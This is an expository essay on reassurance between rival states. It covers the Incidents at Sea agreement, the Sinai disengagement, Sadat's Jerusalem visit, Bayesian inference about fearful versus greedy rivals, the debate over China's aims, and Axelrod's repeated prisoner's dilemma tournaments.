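Dangerous encounters became less common. Both navies mostly kept to the rules in the crowded eastern Mediterranean in October 1973, and the yearly meetings continued after détente ended. Breaches still occurred, as in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Soviet territorial waters to assert a right of passage. The rules covered safe seamanship, not the underlying dispute over whether the American ships should have been there.

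The naval agreement had several advantages over the Basic Principles. It was specific, a breach was easy to see, and neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident. It also did not require either side to give up an important aim. But because it required no such sacrifice, and even a greedy state would want to avoid collisions, it revealed little about either government's ambitions.

In 1996 India and China agreed to a similarly specific rule against opening fire within two kilometres of their disputed border. In June 2020 their soldiers fought there with stones and clubs, and at least 24 men died, but nobody fired a shot. He credits the rule with preventing escalation. But a few months later, each side accused the other of firing warning shots.

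### Watching the Sinai

A limited security regime adds monitoring to the rules while the wider conflict goes on. When the 1973 war ended, Egyptian and Israeli troops held positions on both sides of the Suez Canal, and either army could have attacked with little warning. In January 1974, Israel agreed to pull back from the canal. United Nations troops moved between the armies, and both sides accepted limits on their forces nearby. Egypt could keep no more than 7,000 soldiers and 30 tanks east of the canal.

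A second agreement followed in September 1975. Israel gave up two strategic mountain passes and an oil field, while Egypt let non-military cargo for Israel through the canal. Each side ran a surveillance station near the passes, and up to 200 American civilians watched the approaches with electronic sensors. The United States also flew reconnaissance planes over the area and gave the results to both governments.

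These measures worked without requiring either side to trust the other more. An attacker would have had to cross a buffer zone in full view, giving the defender time to mobilise. In the spiral game described earlier, that warning lowers the gain from a surprise attack, *g*, and the loss from suffering one, *l*. If monitoring cuts *g* from 0.5 to 0.2 and *l* from 1 to 0.3, the highest suspicion at which restraint is rational rises from one-third to 0.8/1.1, or about 73 percent.

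The Sinai was unusually suitable because it was a large, mostly empty desert and both governments accepted the United States as a monitor. Washington also offered them aid, so the arrangement was not the only reason for the quiet that followed. Israel and Syria made a similar agreement for the Golan Heights in 1974. It kept that front mostly calm for fifty years without bringing peace, until the Syrian government fell in December 2024 and Israel sent troops into the buffer zone.

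### Sadat's journey to Jerusalem

An irrevocable commitment is a concession that a leader cannot take back. It is meant for cases where mistrust is so deep that a rival explains away every ordinary gesture. The two standard examples are Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawal from Afghanistan and President Anwar Sadat's visit to Israel.

Sadat had tried a more cautious approach before the 1973 war, offering a partial settlement in the hope of recovering the Sinai. As Stein relates, Israel's leaders were confident that their military superiority would deter him and dismissed the offer. In November 1977 he announced that he was willing to speak in the Israeli parliament, and he did so within two weeks. Israel's chief of staff had warned publicly that the visit might be a trick.

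In his speech, Sadat asked Israel to leave all the land it had occupied in 1967 and called for a Palestinian state. But he conceded recognition of Israel, which Arab governments had refused since 1948, and he did it on live television, so he could not deny it later. He also spoke directly to the Israeli public, whose enthusiasm made it easier for the prime minister, Menachem Begin, to respond.

A rough calculation shows why it mattered that Sadat could not take the visit back. Suppose peace is worth 10 to a sincere leader, while fooling Israel is worth 4 to one who plans another war. Either leader would lose 6 by visiting, through lost Arab support and danger at home. On balance, the sincere leader gains 4 and the deceiver loses 2, so only the sincere one goes. If a leader could later disown the visit and recover half the loss, the deceiver would gain 1 and go too.

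The sincere leader gains only if Israel responds, so with these numbers the visit is worthwhile only if the chance of a response is above 60 percent. This helps explain why Sadat sent an envoy to meet Israel's foreign minister secretly in Morocco two months before the visit.

Sadat suffered heavily for seeking peace. His foreign minister resigned over the visit, most Arab governments broke off relations with Egypt after the peace treaty of 1979, and Islamist soldiers killed him in 1981. The visit also did not produce an agreement by itself, and President Jimmy Carter had to carry proposals between Sadat and Begin at Camp David in 1978. But the treaty survived Sadat's death, and Israel returned the Sinai.

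Some scholars credit deterrence, arguing that Egypt's leaders learned from repeated defeats that they could not win. Stein replies that Egypt went to war again in 1969 and 1973, after its worst defeat, and that most of Sadat's advisers still opposed accommodation after 1973. In her view, Israel's leaders also had to learn. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan had proposed a partial withdrawal from the canal before the 1973 war, but Prime Minister Golda Meir saw no reason to make concessions after a victory. Meir and her colleagues changed their minds only after Israel suffered such heavy losses in winning the 1973 war.

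Stein argues persuasively that defeat alone did not bring peace. Still, Sadat might never have gone to Jerusalem if he could have retaken the Sinai by force, so deterrence deserves part of the credit. Egypt's attack in 1973 also deserves some, which is awkward for both models, because it persuaded Israel to take Egyptian demands seriously.

### Trading concessions

Leaders who cannot risk a gesture like Sadat's can trade smaller concessions, making each step depend on the other side's response. This limits what they can lose if the rival cheats. The strategy requires something to trade, ideally issues that the two sides value differently.

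Britain and France made such a trade in the Entente Cordiale of 1904. France stopped contesting Britain's position in Egypt, and Britain accepted French predominance in Morocco, though the Egyptians and Moroccans had no say. Each power gave up a claim it had little prospect of enforcing. When Germany challenged France over Morocco the following year, Britain backed France, and the colonial bargain began to turn into something like an alliance, helped by a common fear of Germany.

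Trading concessions in small steps gives opponents of a deal time to undermine it. The Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization left the hardest issues, including Jerusalem and the refugees, for later talks. Each side knew that the other's leaders would suffer politically if the talks failed, so each waited for the other to concede more. Meanwhile, hard-liners used violence to turn opinion against the process, and in November 1995 a Jewish ultranationalist killed the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin. Leaders may do better to prepare slowly and in secret, then move fast once the public knows.

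### How enemies become friends

Most of Stein's strategies aim to prevent war. In *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), Charles Kupchan asks how rivals reach a peace so secure that war becomes unthinkable. He finds a sequence of four phases, although real cases vary.

| Phase | What the two states do | What each judges about the other | Resulting attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One makes a concession | Its intent | Hope |
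| 2 | Both show restraint repeatedly | Its broader motives | Confidence |
| 3 | Their societies mix through trade and contact | Its political character | Trust |
| 4 | Leaders and publics describe the two as a community | Its identity | Solidarity |

The sequence begins when a state faces more threats than it can handle and tries to befriend one of its enemies. It gives up something valuable in a way that is clear and hard to reverse, such as by withdrawing from disputed land. Kupchan finds that the stronger side usually goes first. Being exploited would harm it less, and its concession looks voluntary, while a weaker state's would look like submission.

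In this account, the stronger state makes its offer because it is overstretched. If its rival knows this, the offer may not look voluntary. Britain's concessions to the United States around 1900 suggest that such an offer can still reassure. Americans could see that Britain had troubles elsewhere, but Britain was still strong enough to refuse.

Sadat led the weaker side, so his journey does not fit the usual pattern. But Egypt and Israel have not reached the kind of peace that Kupchan is explaining, because they have kept their treaty for decades with little warmth between their societies. A weaker state can apparently start a cold peace, at least once it has shown that it can hurt the stronger one.

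Trade comes third in the sequence, after the political concessions. If this order is right, the enormous growth in trade between the United States and China could not have made them friends while their strategic disputes remained.

### Exploitation, vagueness and worried allies

A greedy rival may take advantage of reassurance, or offer false reassurance of its own, as Hitler did in 1938. Defenders of reassurance answer that a government can hedge and start with small steps, as in the calculations in the previous section. This answer is good for surveillance flights and naval rules but weaker for measures meant to reveal motives, which prove nothing unless the government sacrifices or risks something substantial.

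Yoder notes that in formal models the greediest states do not pose as friendly, because they would rather press their demands at once. This limits the danger of deception, since the states most likely to fool a defender are moderately greedy ones that can wait.

Critics also find the idea of need too vague. Almost every aggressor feels that time is running out, so historians who look for desperation will usually find it. Lebow and Stein's best reply is that historians can learn what worried leaders before they acted from records of their private discussions. Governments rarely have such records in time to use them. *Reassurance strategy*, a dissertation based on case studies, concludes that the outcome depends on leaders, domestic politics and alliances on both sides, and that no single theory explains it. This is probably true, but it doesn't much help a government predict whether an overture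 will work. Individual measures are easier to judge. For example, a navy can tell whether its ships are having fewer collisions.

A state's allies worry that a friendly move toward a rival will come at their expense. West German leaders opposed Eisenhower's attempt at accommodation with Khrushchev, and Egypt's Arab partners treated Sadat as a traitor. Consulting allies beforehand can help, and they too benefit from avoiding a war. But consultation does little if the rival's main demand is that the state stop protecting one of its friends.

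### Proposals for the United States and China

All three problems arise in He's proposals for the United States and China, which move from words to restraint, then norms, and finally formal regimes.

1. **Public commitments.** Washington would renounce regime change and containment and reaffirm its "one China" policy. Beijing would say that it does not want to overturn the international order and has no deadline for unification with Taiwan.
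2. **Restraint.** The United States would conduct fewer naval patrols and surveillance flights close to China, and avoid high-profile arms sales to Taiwan. China would hold fewer large, unannounced exercises around Taiwan, keep its ships and aircraft at a safe distance from American ones, and rein in the maritime militia it uses in disputed waters.
3. **Norms.** The two would tacitly trade fewer American patrols for less Chinese coercion at sea, make wider use of an existing code for unplanned naval encounters, and leave each other's military command systems out of cyberattacks.
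4. **Regimes.** They would set up regular crisis communications, negotiate arms control and support a security council for the western Pacific.

The opening commitments are the least convincing part. Leaders on both sides have already said some of these things, as He acknowledges, and an insincere government could easily repeat them. The two sides could also interpret a promise not to practise "containment" differently, as happened with the Basic Principles. American officials might see limits on chip exports as ordinary security policy, while Chinese officials might see them as proof that Washington had lied.

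The rules on safe distances and naval encounters look more promising because they resemble the Incidents at Sea agreement. They might prevent a collision from becoming a crisis, although they would do little to change what either government thinks the other wants.

Limiting arms sales to Taiwan would be a stronger signal, since Washington would be giving something up. It would also alarm Taiwan and perhaps Japan, and could make an invasion easier if China turned out to be greedy. The United States could instead stay firm on Taiwan and offer reassurance on matters such as the rules of the world economy, where, as Yoder observes, it is still unsure what China wants.

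He expects the rivalry to get worse before leaders accept the need for reassurance, and warns that either public may see reassurance as appeasement. He thinks the United States should lead by example because it is the stronger power, and Kupchan's cases would also suggest this.

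## Can a fearful rival be told from a greedy one?

A government that wants to fit its policy to its rival must judge the rival's motives mostly from its behaviour, but much of what states do makes sense for either a frightened state or a greedy one. A state might build missiles because it expects an attack or because it is planning one. If almost any state in the rival's position would build missiles, the government learns almost nothing about the rival's motives from seeing it do so.

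### How much one gesture proves

An act is evidence of a state's motive only to the extent that security-seeking and greedy states differ in how likely they are to do it. For example, an observer might think a rival is equally likely to be either kind before the rival pulls some troops back from the border. The observer believes that 90 percent of security-seeking states would do this in the rival's place, but that 60 percent of greedy states would too, because the move gives up little and looks good abroad.

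Out of 100 possible rivals, 50 are security seekers, of whom 45 pull back, and 50 are greedy, of whom 30 pull back. That leaves 75 who fit what the observer saw, and 45 of them are security seekers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60 percent

So a friendly gesture raises an open-minded observer's estimate that the rival is a security seeker only from 50 percent to 60. A refusal would have been more informative, lowering the estimate to 20 percent, because only 5 of the security seekers would refuse, compared with 20 of the greedy states. The table compares this gesture with one that requires less sacrifice and one that requires more.

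| Act | Security seekers who would do it | Greedy states that would do it | Chance of a security seeker if the rival does it | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare peaceful aims | 99% | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Pull back some troops | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Give up a strategic mountain range | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

Giving up the mountains is strong evidence that a rival is not greedy, but most security seekers would not dare to do it. An observer who insists on a sacrifice of that size will usually not see one, even when the rival is harmless.

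Five independent gestures, each as informative as the pullback, would raise the estimate from 50 percent to 88. But small gestures are seldom independent. If the 30 greedy states pulled back to lull the observer, they will do it again next year, and so will the 45 security seekers. The estimate then stays at 60 percent however often the rival repeats the gesture. The observer would learn more from a different act that those 30 states would be reluctant to take.

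### Why hawks and doves disagree about the same act

Two careful observers can see the pullback and still rationally disagree about the rival's motives, because they started with different beliefs. Someone who initially saw only a 10 percent chance that the rival was security-seeking should raise that estimate to 14 percent.

A problem arises when an observer's prior belief also determines what they think the act means. In 1956 the Soviet Union announced a cut of 1.2 million men in its armed forces. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, attributed the cut to economic need and suggested the men might go to work making more dangerous weapons. The political scientist Ole Holsti used Dulles as his example of a man who could fit any news into his image of the enemy. In the terms of the table, Dulles thought a greedy Soviet Union was as likely to cut its forces as a peaceful one,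 so the cut could not change his mind.

An observer may be right about that. But if a refusal to cut would have made them more suspicious, they cannot dismiss the cut as worthless evidence, and it has to lower their suspicion at least slightly. Doves make the same mistake in reverse when they attribute every hostile act to fear. One safeguard is for officials to decide beforehand what would change their minds. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) recommends that Washington specify what it would like to see from China.

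### What a greedy state could fake

Scholars have proposed several kinds of evidence that might distinguish fear from greed. But a rising greedy state has strong reasons to fake this evidence because, as Yoder explains, stronger states may act to stop its growth if it shows its aims too early.

Military posture is the most visible evidence of a rival's motives. Governments at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree on which weapons were offensive, and even a clear distinction may not help much. When defensive weapons are more efficient, many greedy states will buy them too. When offensive weapons are more efficient, a purely defensive force is good evidence of peaceful aims, but few peaceful states will choose one because it leaves them less safe.

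Concessions have a similar weakness. A greedy state will sign an arms treaty that leaves it relatively stronger, so Yoder argues that a treaty is evidence of good intentions only if it favours the other side. A greedy state can also join an international organisation at little expense. It may be less willing to help fund one, but a peaceful state may also prefer to let others pay. In the late nineteenth century, British leaders had trouble telling whether the protectionist United States opposed open trade or was taking advantage of open British markets while keeping its own tariffs.

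Andrew Kydd's article *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) looks at how a state treats weak neighbours and minorities at home, who cannot fight back. A greedy state gives up an easy gain when it leaves a weak neighbour alone, so this restraint is hard to fake unless a stronger power was protecting the neighbour. Harshness is more ambiguous. The United States pushed Britain hard over several disputes in the Western Hemisphere, but once it got its way there, the two countries wanted much the same things elsewhere. A British official who judged American ambitions by the dispute over Venezuela would have overestimated them.

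Kydd also counts ideology as evidence. A leader who has preached peace at home may lose support by starting a war, and Kydd thinks this gives a would-be conqueror reason to avoid such preaching. Yoder doubts that the loss would be large, because voters tend to punish leaders for concessions more than for toughness. Hitler's case supports both views. He gave many speeches about peace in his first years in power. In November 1938 he complained privately to German newspaper editors that circumstances had forced him to talk this way for years, and that the public might now believe it. The speeches had created a real obstacle, but it did not stop him from invading Poland ten months later.

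Internal documents are the hardest evidence to fake, but even those never meant for foreign readers can be ambiguous. Gustav Stresemann, Germany's foreign minister, shared the Nobel Peace Prize for the Locarno treaties of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders. In a letter that became public after his death, he told the former crown prince that Germany must first manoeuvre and avoid big decisions, and listed recovering lost eastern territory among his aims. Some historians read this as his real programme, while others point out that he was trying to win over a nationalist prince.

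The remaining option is to test the rival by giving it a chance to misbehave. Yoder mentions that a declining power could withdraw from one region and watch what the rising power does there. The test works only if the region is valuable enough to tempt a greedy state. For example, a greedy state might have to choose between seizing the region now and behaving well for a 50 percent chance of taking something worth 10 later. Waiting is worth 5 to it, so it will ignore a region worth 3 and pass the test. Yoder also suggests containing the rising power to a limited extent whatever it does. If this cuts the greedy state's later chances to 20 percent, waiting is worth only 2, so it will seize the region and fail the test. But a harmless state would have to endure the same containment.

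### Rosato against Glaser and Kydd

Pessimists conclude from this that great powers can never learn enough about each other to feel secure. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), made this uncertainty one of the foundations of his theory. He argued that because no state can be sure another will not attack it, each tries to become as powerful as it can.

Rosato (2021), in *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, gives the fullest version of the argument. He thinks states lack reliable information about what their rivals intend now and have no way of knowing what they will intend later. Present intentions are in the heads of a few leaders, even in democracies. He also separates intentions from goals. In a 2015 brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, he writes that a state known to want only security may still plan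 to get it by eliminating its rivals. Goals don't become clear with time either, since historians with the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or dominance.

Rosato's book examines relations that optimists consider their best cases, including Germany and Russia under Bismarck, Britain and the United States around 1900, Japan and the United States in the 1920s, and the end of the Cold War. He finds that leaders in every case remained acutely uncertain about the other side. Irfan (2023), reviewing the book, is impressed by the theory but finds it odd that great powers as obsessed with security as Rosato believes would stop competing because they ran short of resources, as he says Britain and the Soviet Union did.

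Glaser and Kydd think states can learn enough about each other's motives to act on. Glaser argues that two states that recognise each other as security seekers should have little difficulty cooperating, and that uncertainty alone does not force them to compete. Kydd holds that security seekers can usually recognise each other, especially when open domestic politics lets foreigners watch policy debates. In his later book, as Acharya and Ramsay summarise it, he argues that rational states that start out deeply distrustful can reduce their distrust to a manageable level through costly gestures. Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato in an exchange titled *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015/16).

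Much of the disagreement is about how sure a government needs to be of a rival's motives. Rosato shows that leaders seldom become confident, but a modest change of belief can be enough to change policy. In the earlier example of the two errors, firmness was best when the chance of greed was above 43 percent. An observer who starts at 50 percent should therefore stand firm. After the troop pullback, the chance of greed falls to 40 percent, so the observer should switch to reassurance with a hedge.

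The pessimists have a stronger case when a mistake would mean conquest. A state that must be 87.5 percent sure of its rival before it disarms gets little help from a gesture that raises its confidence to 60 percent. Glaser and Kydd's arguments are therefore easier to defend for naval rules, troop positions and arms limits with inspections than for disarmament. Great powers with secure nuclear forces seldom have to stake their survival on a rival's good faith, so most of their decisions carry less risk.

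### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

These theories describe what a sensible observer could learn. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and the book that followed it, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), examine what real observers paid attention to. She studied British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

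Keren Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how states judge a rival's intentions. The first is that observers look at costly actions, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding organisation. The second is that they look at the rival's weapons, especially big changes in its forces. The third is her own, which she calls selective attention: leaders and intelligence services each notice what their beliefs, experience and jobs have prepared them to notice. She found strong support in the archives for selective attention and mixed support for the other two.

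Leaders relied heavily on vivid information, above all their impressions of foreign leaders they had met, and often ignored their own experts. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler would keep his word. Officials who were already hawkish tended to dismiss even gestures that required real sacrifice as tricks or signs of economic trouble. Carter's advisers had argued for years about what Soviet activity in Africa meant. Carter said publicly that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had changed his own opinion more than anything else during his time in office.

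Intelligence services mostly counted weapons. They had spent years learning how to do it, and it was what their organisations rewarded.

Neither counting weapons nor relying on personal impressions is well suited to telling a fearful rival from a greedy one. Either kind of rival might build up its forces, so an accurate count of missiles may reveal little about why it wants them, and charm is among the easiest things for a greedy leader to fake. However, Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who had judged correctly, and personal impressions are not always wrong. A leader's impression of Mikhail Gorbachev could be a better guide to his intentions than a count of Soviet tanks.

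Lin and Ralston's survey suggests the audience still matters as much as the signal. In December 2022 they questioned 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public about China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of ports, railways and other projects abroad. Some respondents read that China was waiving and restructuring African debts, which costs it money. Reading this lowered the threat think tank researchers saw by half a point on a 0-to-6 scale. Nothing they tried reassured the policymakers, who had served under Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump and saw the greatest threat to begin with.

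An appeal to fairness, which told respondents that China was only doing in Africa what the United States did there, raised perceived threat slightly, by about 0.23 points among policymakers and the public. A sentence in a survey is a weak substitute for a real concession, and the questions concerned one Chinese programme rather than China's aims as a whole. Still, if the same gesture reassures researchers but not officials, a government that wants to send a costly signal has to consider its audience as well as its cost.

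### Putting off the judgement, and rivals who change

Governments often put off deciding whether a rival is fearful or greedy. David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) argues that established powers often cooperate with rising ones that may later threaten them because the established powers' leaders have short time horizons. These leaders cannot yet know the rising power's long-term aims, which even its own leaders may not know, but they benefit immediately from trade with it and its help against other enemies. The rising power is usually more patient and has good reason to encourage the delay. Edelstein finds this pattern in the European response to Germany after 1871 and in American policy toward China after the Cold War.

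A leader who gives less weight to the future may wait too long to contain a rising power. Suppose containing it now does 10 units of harm to the leader's country, and failing to contain it does 30 units later if it turns out to be greedy. A government that cares equally about present and future should act once the chance of greed exceeds one-third. A leader who expects to be out of office when the later harm occurs, and gives it half as much weight, will wait until the chance exceeds two-thirds. By then the rival may be so strong that containing it would do more than 10 units of harm.

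Edelstein's account helps explain why early cooperation with a rising power is poor evidence that anyone trusted it. It also suggests that the later turn to hostility has less to do with learning about the rival's character than with a once-distant threat becoming near.

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a correct judgement of a rival can go out of date. Understanding Stresemann in 1928 would not have helped a French official judge the German government of 1938. An observer who is 90 percent sure that a rival is security-seeking now, but sees a 3 percent chance each year that it will turn permanently greedy, should be only 49 percent sure that it will still be security-seeking in twenty years.

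Rosato considers this problem worse than the lack of information about the present. It is a strong argument against irreversible concessions to a state whose politics could change quickly, but a weaker one against measures such as the Sinai buffer zone, which would have given Israel warning of an attack whoever governed Egypt. States face the same uncertainty about their allies, yet manage to live with them.

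### What does China want?

All of these difficulties appear in the current dispute over China's aims. Many American scholars and officials believe that China wants to dominate Asia and perhaps replace the United States as the leading world power. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan 2025) challenged this view with an analysis of 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by China's leader, Xi Jinping. The analysis drew on People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and Qiushi, its theory journal, and traced phrases such as "struggle" and "no intention to replace the United States".

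They concluded that China's aims are unambiguous, enduring and limited. In their reading, China cares about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade, and its leaders worry more about trouble at home than about expansion. They add that almost all the main issues go back at least to the Qing dynasty in the nineteenth century, so Xi did not invent them and China's growing power has not added to them. They think that a hostile American military posture in the Pacific may therefore create needless tension.

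One objection is that a greedy China would publish much the same articles. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones writes in *The Challenges of Asking "What China Wants"* (2026) that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and his coauthors had anticipated this objection, noting that the same statements appear in primary schools, so they are at least what the government wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones answers that this may still differ from what the leaders believe.

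*What Does China Want?*, a commentary in the newsletter Pekingnology, makes a better defence. It points out that many analysts dismiss China's peaceful statements as propaganda but take its threatening ones as sincere, and it argues that years of peaceful teaching make a later war politically harder to start. Kydd makes the same argument about ideology. Hitler's complaint to the editors suggests that the difficulty is real but that a determined leader can overcome it. If 95 percent of security-seeking governments and 80 percent of greedy ones would teach peace in school, peaceful textbooks would raise the probability that a government is security-seeking only from 50 to 54 percent.

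Other critics question how the study's sources were interpreted. In *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli, Hall and colleagues, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing normally uses to criticize it. In its national security white paper of May 2025, for example, China accuses "some countries" of waging tariff, trade and technology wars against it, a clear reference to the United States.

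Another letter in the collection objects that China has taken more risks as its capabilities have grown, and that the study overlooks China's clashes with its neighbours. Both sides could be right, because a state can pursue old aims more forcefully once it has the means. A growing list of aims would count against Kang and his coauthors. A similar question, raised in Pekingnology, is whether China will now use coercion in more disputes or has only become tougher in the old ones.

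China's treatment of weaker neighbours is harder to fake than textbooks, but it gives mixed evidence of China's intentions. The political scientist Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949 and found that it had offered compromises in 17. Tajikistan, a small and poor neighbour, ceded only a fraction of the land China had claimed. Fravel attributes many of these compromises to unrest inside China, which made its leaders want quiet borders, so the compromises may reflect need more than contentment. China has been far less accommodating at sea. Yoder lists four reasons why it might want control of the South China Sea: natural resources, military power, command of trade routes and national identity. Only some of these motives would threaten the United States, and China has reason to stress the ones that would not.

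In *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, Scobell and He (2026) agree with Kang and his coauthors that Beijing is inward-looking, but give more weight to fear. They argue that Chinese leaders believe the United States wants to break up their country and end Communist Party rule. They criticise American analysts for inferring China's aims from its growing capabilities, and observe that Chinese leaders likewise infer American aims from American forces and alliances. In a 2024 survey by Tsinghua University, 87.5 percent of Chinese respondents thought the United States was trying to contain China's development. If Scobell and He are right, China is insecure, whatever other motives it has, and threatening it will carry the risks the spiral model describes.

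Both sides agree that China wants Taiwan. Kang and his coauthors count this among China's limited aims because, they argue, the rest of the region has accepted that Taiwan is Chinese. Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, has argued that China could go on from Taiwan to the Philippines or Vietnam. The two views lead to different predictions about what China would do after taking the island, but testing those predictions would deprive the people of Taiwan of their self-government and might greatly strengthen a greedy China.

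## Are conciliatory moves returned? Repeated games and interstate crises

A government that cannot tell whether its rival is frightened or greedy might look for a policy that works tolerably well against both. The usual candidate is reciprocity, which answers cooperation with cooperation and coercion with coercion. It should calm a frightened rival and let a greedy one gain little before retaliation begins. But it is worth trying only if real rivals return conciliatory moves often enough.

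### Axelrod's tournaments

In the late 1970s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to write computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another in games of 200 moves. On each move, two programs that both cooperated got 3 points each, and two that both defected got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Fourteen programs entered, and the shortest, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other program's previous move. Anatol Rapoport, the critic of deterrence theory whom Jervis had heard at Berkeley, submitted it.

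Tit-for-tat can never outscore the program it is playing, because it never defects more often than its opponent. It won on total points, by getting close to the maximum of 600 with every program that would cooperate. The eight entries that never defected first, or did so only in the last few moves, took the top eight places. More cunning strategies tended to lower their own scores. A program called Joss played like tit-for-tat, except that it defected a tenth of the time after its opponent had cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, the first of these defections set off a string of alternating retaliations, and another soon led both programs to defect on every move. Joss finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236.

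Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described a second tournament with 62 entrants, who all knew the results of the first. They knew, for example, that a more forgiving program, which retaliated only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it this time, and it came 24th. Other entrants had prepared for such generosity. A program called Tester defected on the first move. If its opponent retaliated, Tester backed off and played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it soon defected on every other move, which never provoked a program that waited for two defections in a row.

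Tester resembled the probing aggressor in the deterrence model. Tit-for-tat retaliated at once, and it won again.

Tit-for-tat's victory depended partly on who else had entered. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, a more elaborate version of tit-for-tat that could escape from endless retaliation, won 31 percent. But when they added the original entries to a much larger collection, for a total of 272 programs, tit-for-tat did not reach the top 16. The leaders cooperated with each other and exploited the weaker programs. Tit-for-tat does best when most of the other programs tend to cooperate, as they did in 1980.

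### One misread move

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments had accurate information about each other's moves, which governments often lack. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and in round 3 B mistakes A's cooperation for defection.

| Round | A | B | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | B thinks that A defected |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | B retaliates |
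| 5 | defects | cooperates | A retaliates for round 4 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | B retaliates for round 5 |

The last two rounds then repeat, and each side averages 2.5 points instead of 3. Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it is as likely to make both sides defect every time as to restore peace. In a very long game, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves and average 2.25 points, no better than if they had chosen their moves by tossing coins. Making mistakes rarer lengthens the good and bad spells equally. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated spiral game, conflict did not disappear however rare misreadings became.

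A player can repair the damage by sometimes letting a defection pass. If A and B each ignore one defection in four, the exchange ends after three retaliations on average. But forgiveness also reduces the expected penalty for cheating. A player who defects once against such an opponent, then cooperates again, gains 2 points immediately and has a 75 percent chance of losing 3 in the next round. The expected loss is 2.25, so cheating brings a net loss on average, but it would bring a net gain if the opponent ignored more than one defection in three. The right amount of forgiveness therefore depends on how often the rival's apparent defections are mistakes, so a government using a reciprocating strategy still has to make some judgement about its rival's motives.

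*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod 1995) compares remedies for accidental defections. A generous version of tit-for-tat did very well against players who had made no allowance for accidents, but a contrite version did better against players who had. A contrite player who defects by accident accepts the retaliation without answering it, which ends the exchange quickly and gives the other side no opening to exploit. However, the player must know that it gave offence. In the example above, A did nothing wrong in round 3 and does not know that B misread it, so B's retaliation looks to A like an unprovoked attack.

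When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 percent of the moves in the second tournament, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent of moves, and tit-for-tat dropped below Borufsen's entry, which came tenth. Tit-for-tat still won when Axelrod earlier added misreading at the same rate to his first tournament, so the harm from noise also depends on the other players.

Axelrod advised governments to answer a provocation promptly but with a slightly smaller response. If every reply is 80 percent as large as the move before it, the tenth reply is about a tenth the size of the original provocation. States can scale their replies, for example by sending one division in answer to three, whereas the programs in his tournaments could only cooperate or defect.

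### People in the laboratory

Repetition also changes the kind of game the players are in. Suppose each round has a 75 percent chance of being followed by another, so that a game lasts four rounds on average, and that everyone either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. Under Axelrod's scoring, a player can expect these totals.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
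| **Play tit-for-tat** | 12 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 8 | 4 |

These are the preferences of a stag hunt. A player should choose tit-for-tat if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that its partner will do the same. If the game lasts only two and a half rounds on average, that threshold rises to 50 percent. Even a somewhat greedy state that expects to deal with its rival for a long time may therefore hold back from cooperation mainly out of fear, in which case reassurance could help.

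Players in laboratory games respond to these incentives. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2018) pooled data from many experiments and found more cooperation when long-term self-interest could sustain it. But cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was worthwhile even for a player who seriously doubted that the partner would cooperate. The same economists' earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that where self-interest could not sustain cooperation, people cooperated less and less as they gained experience. The effect of doubt supports the spiral model's emphasis on fear, while the decline in cooperation supports the deterrence model because it suggests that goodwill does not last when players can gain by exploiting it.

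In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber added noise to repeated games. In most sessions, a computer reversed one in eight of the moves players chose. In the games where self-interest could sustain cooperation, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient (they did not retaliate for a first defection), and many were also forgiving (they tried to return to cooperation after punishing). FORRT's entry of the same name in an online atlas of replications records that another team replicated the study successfully in 2016.

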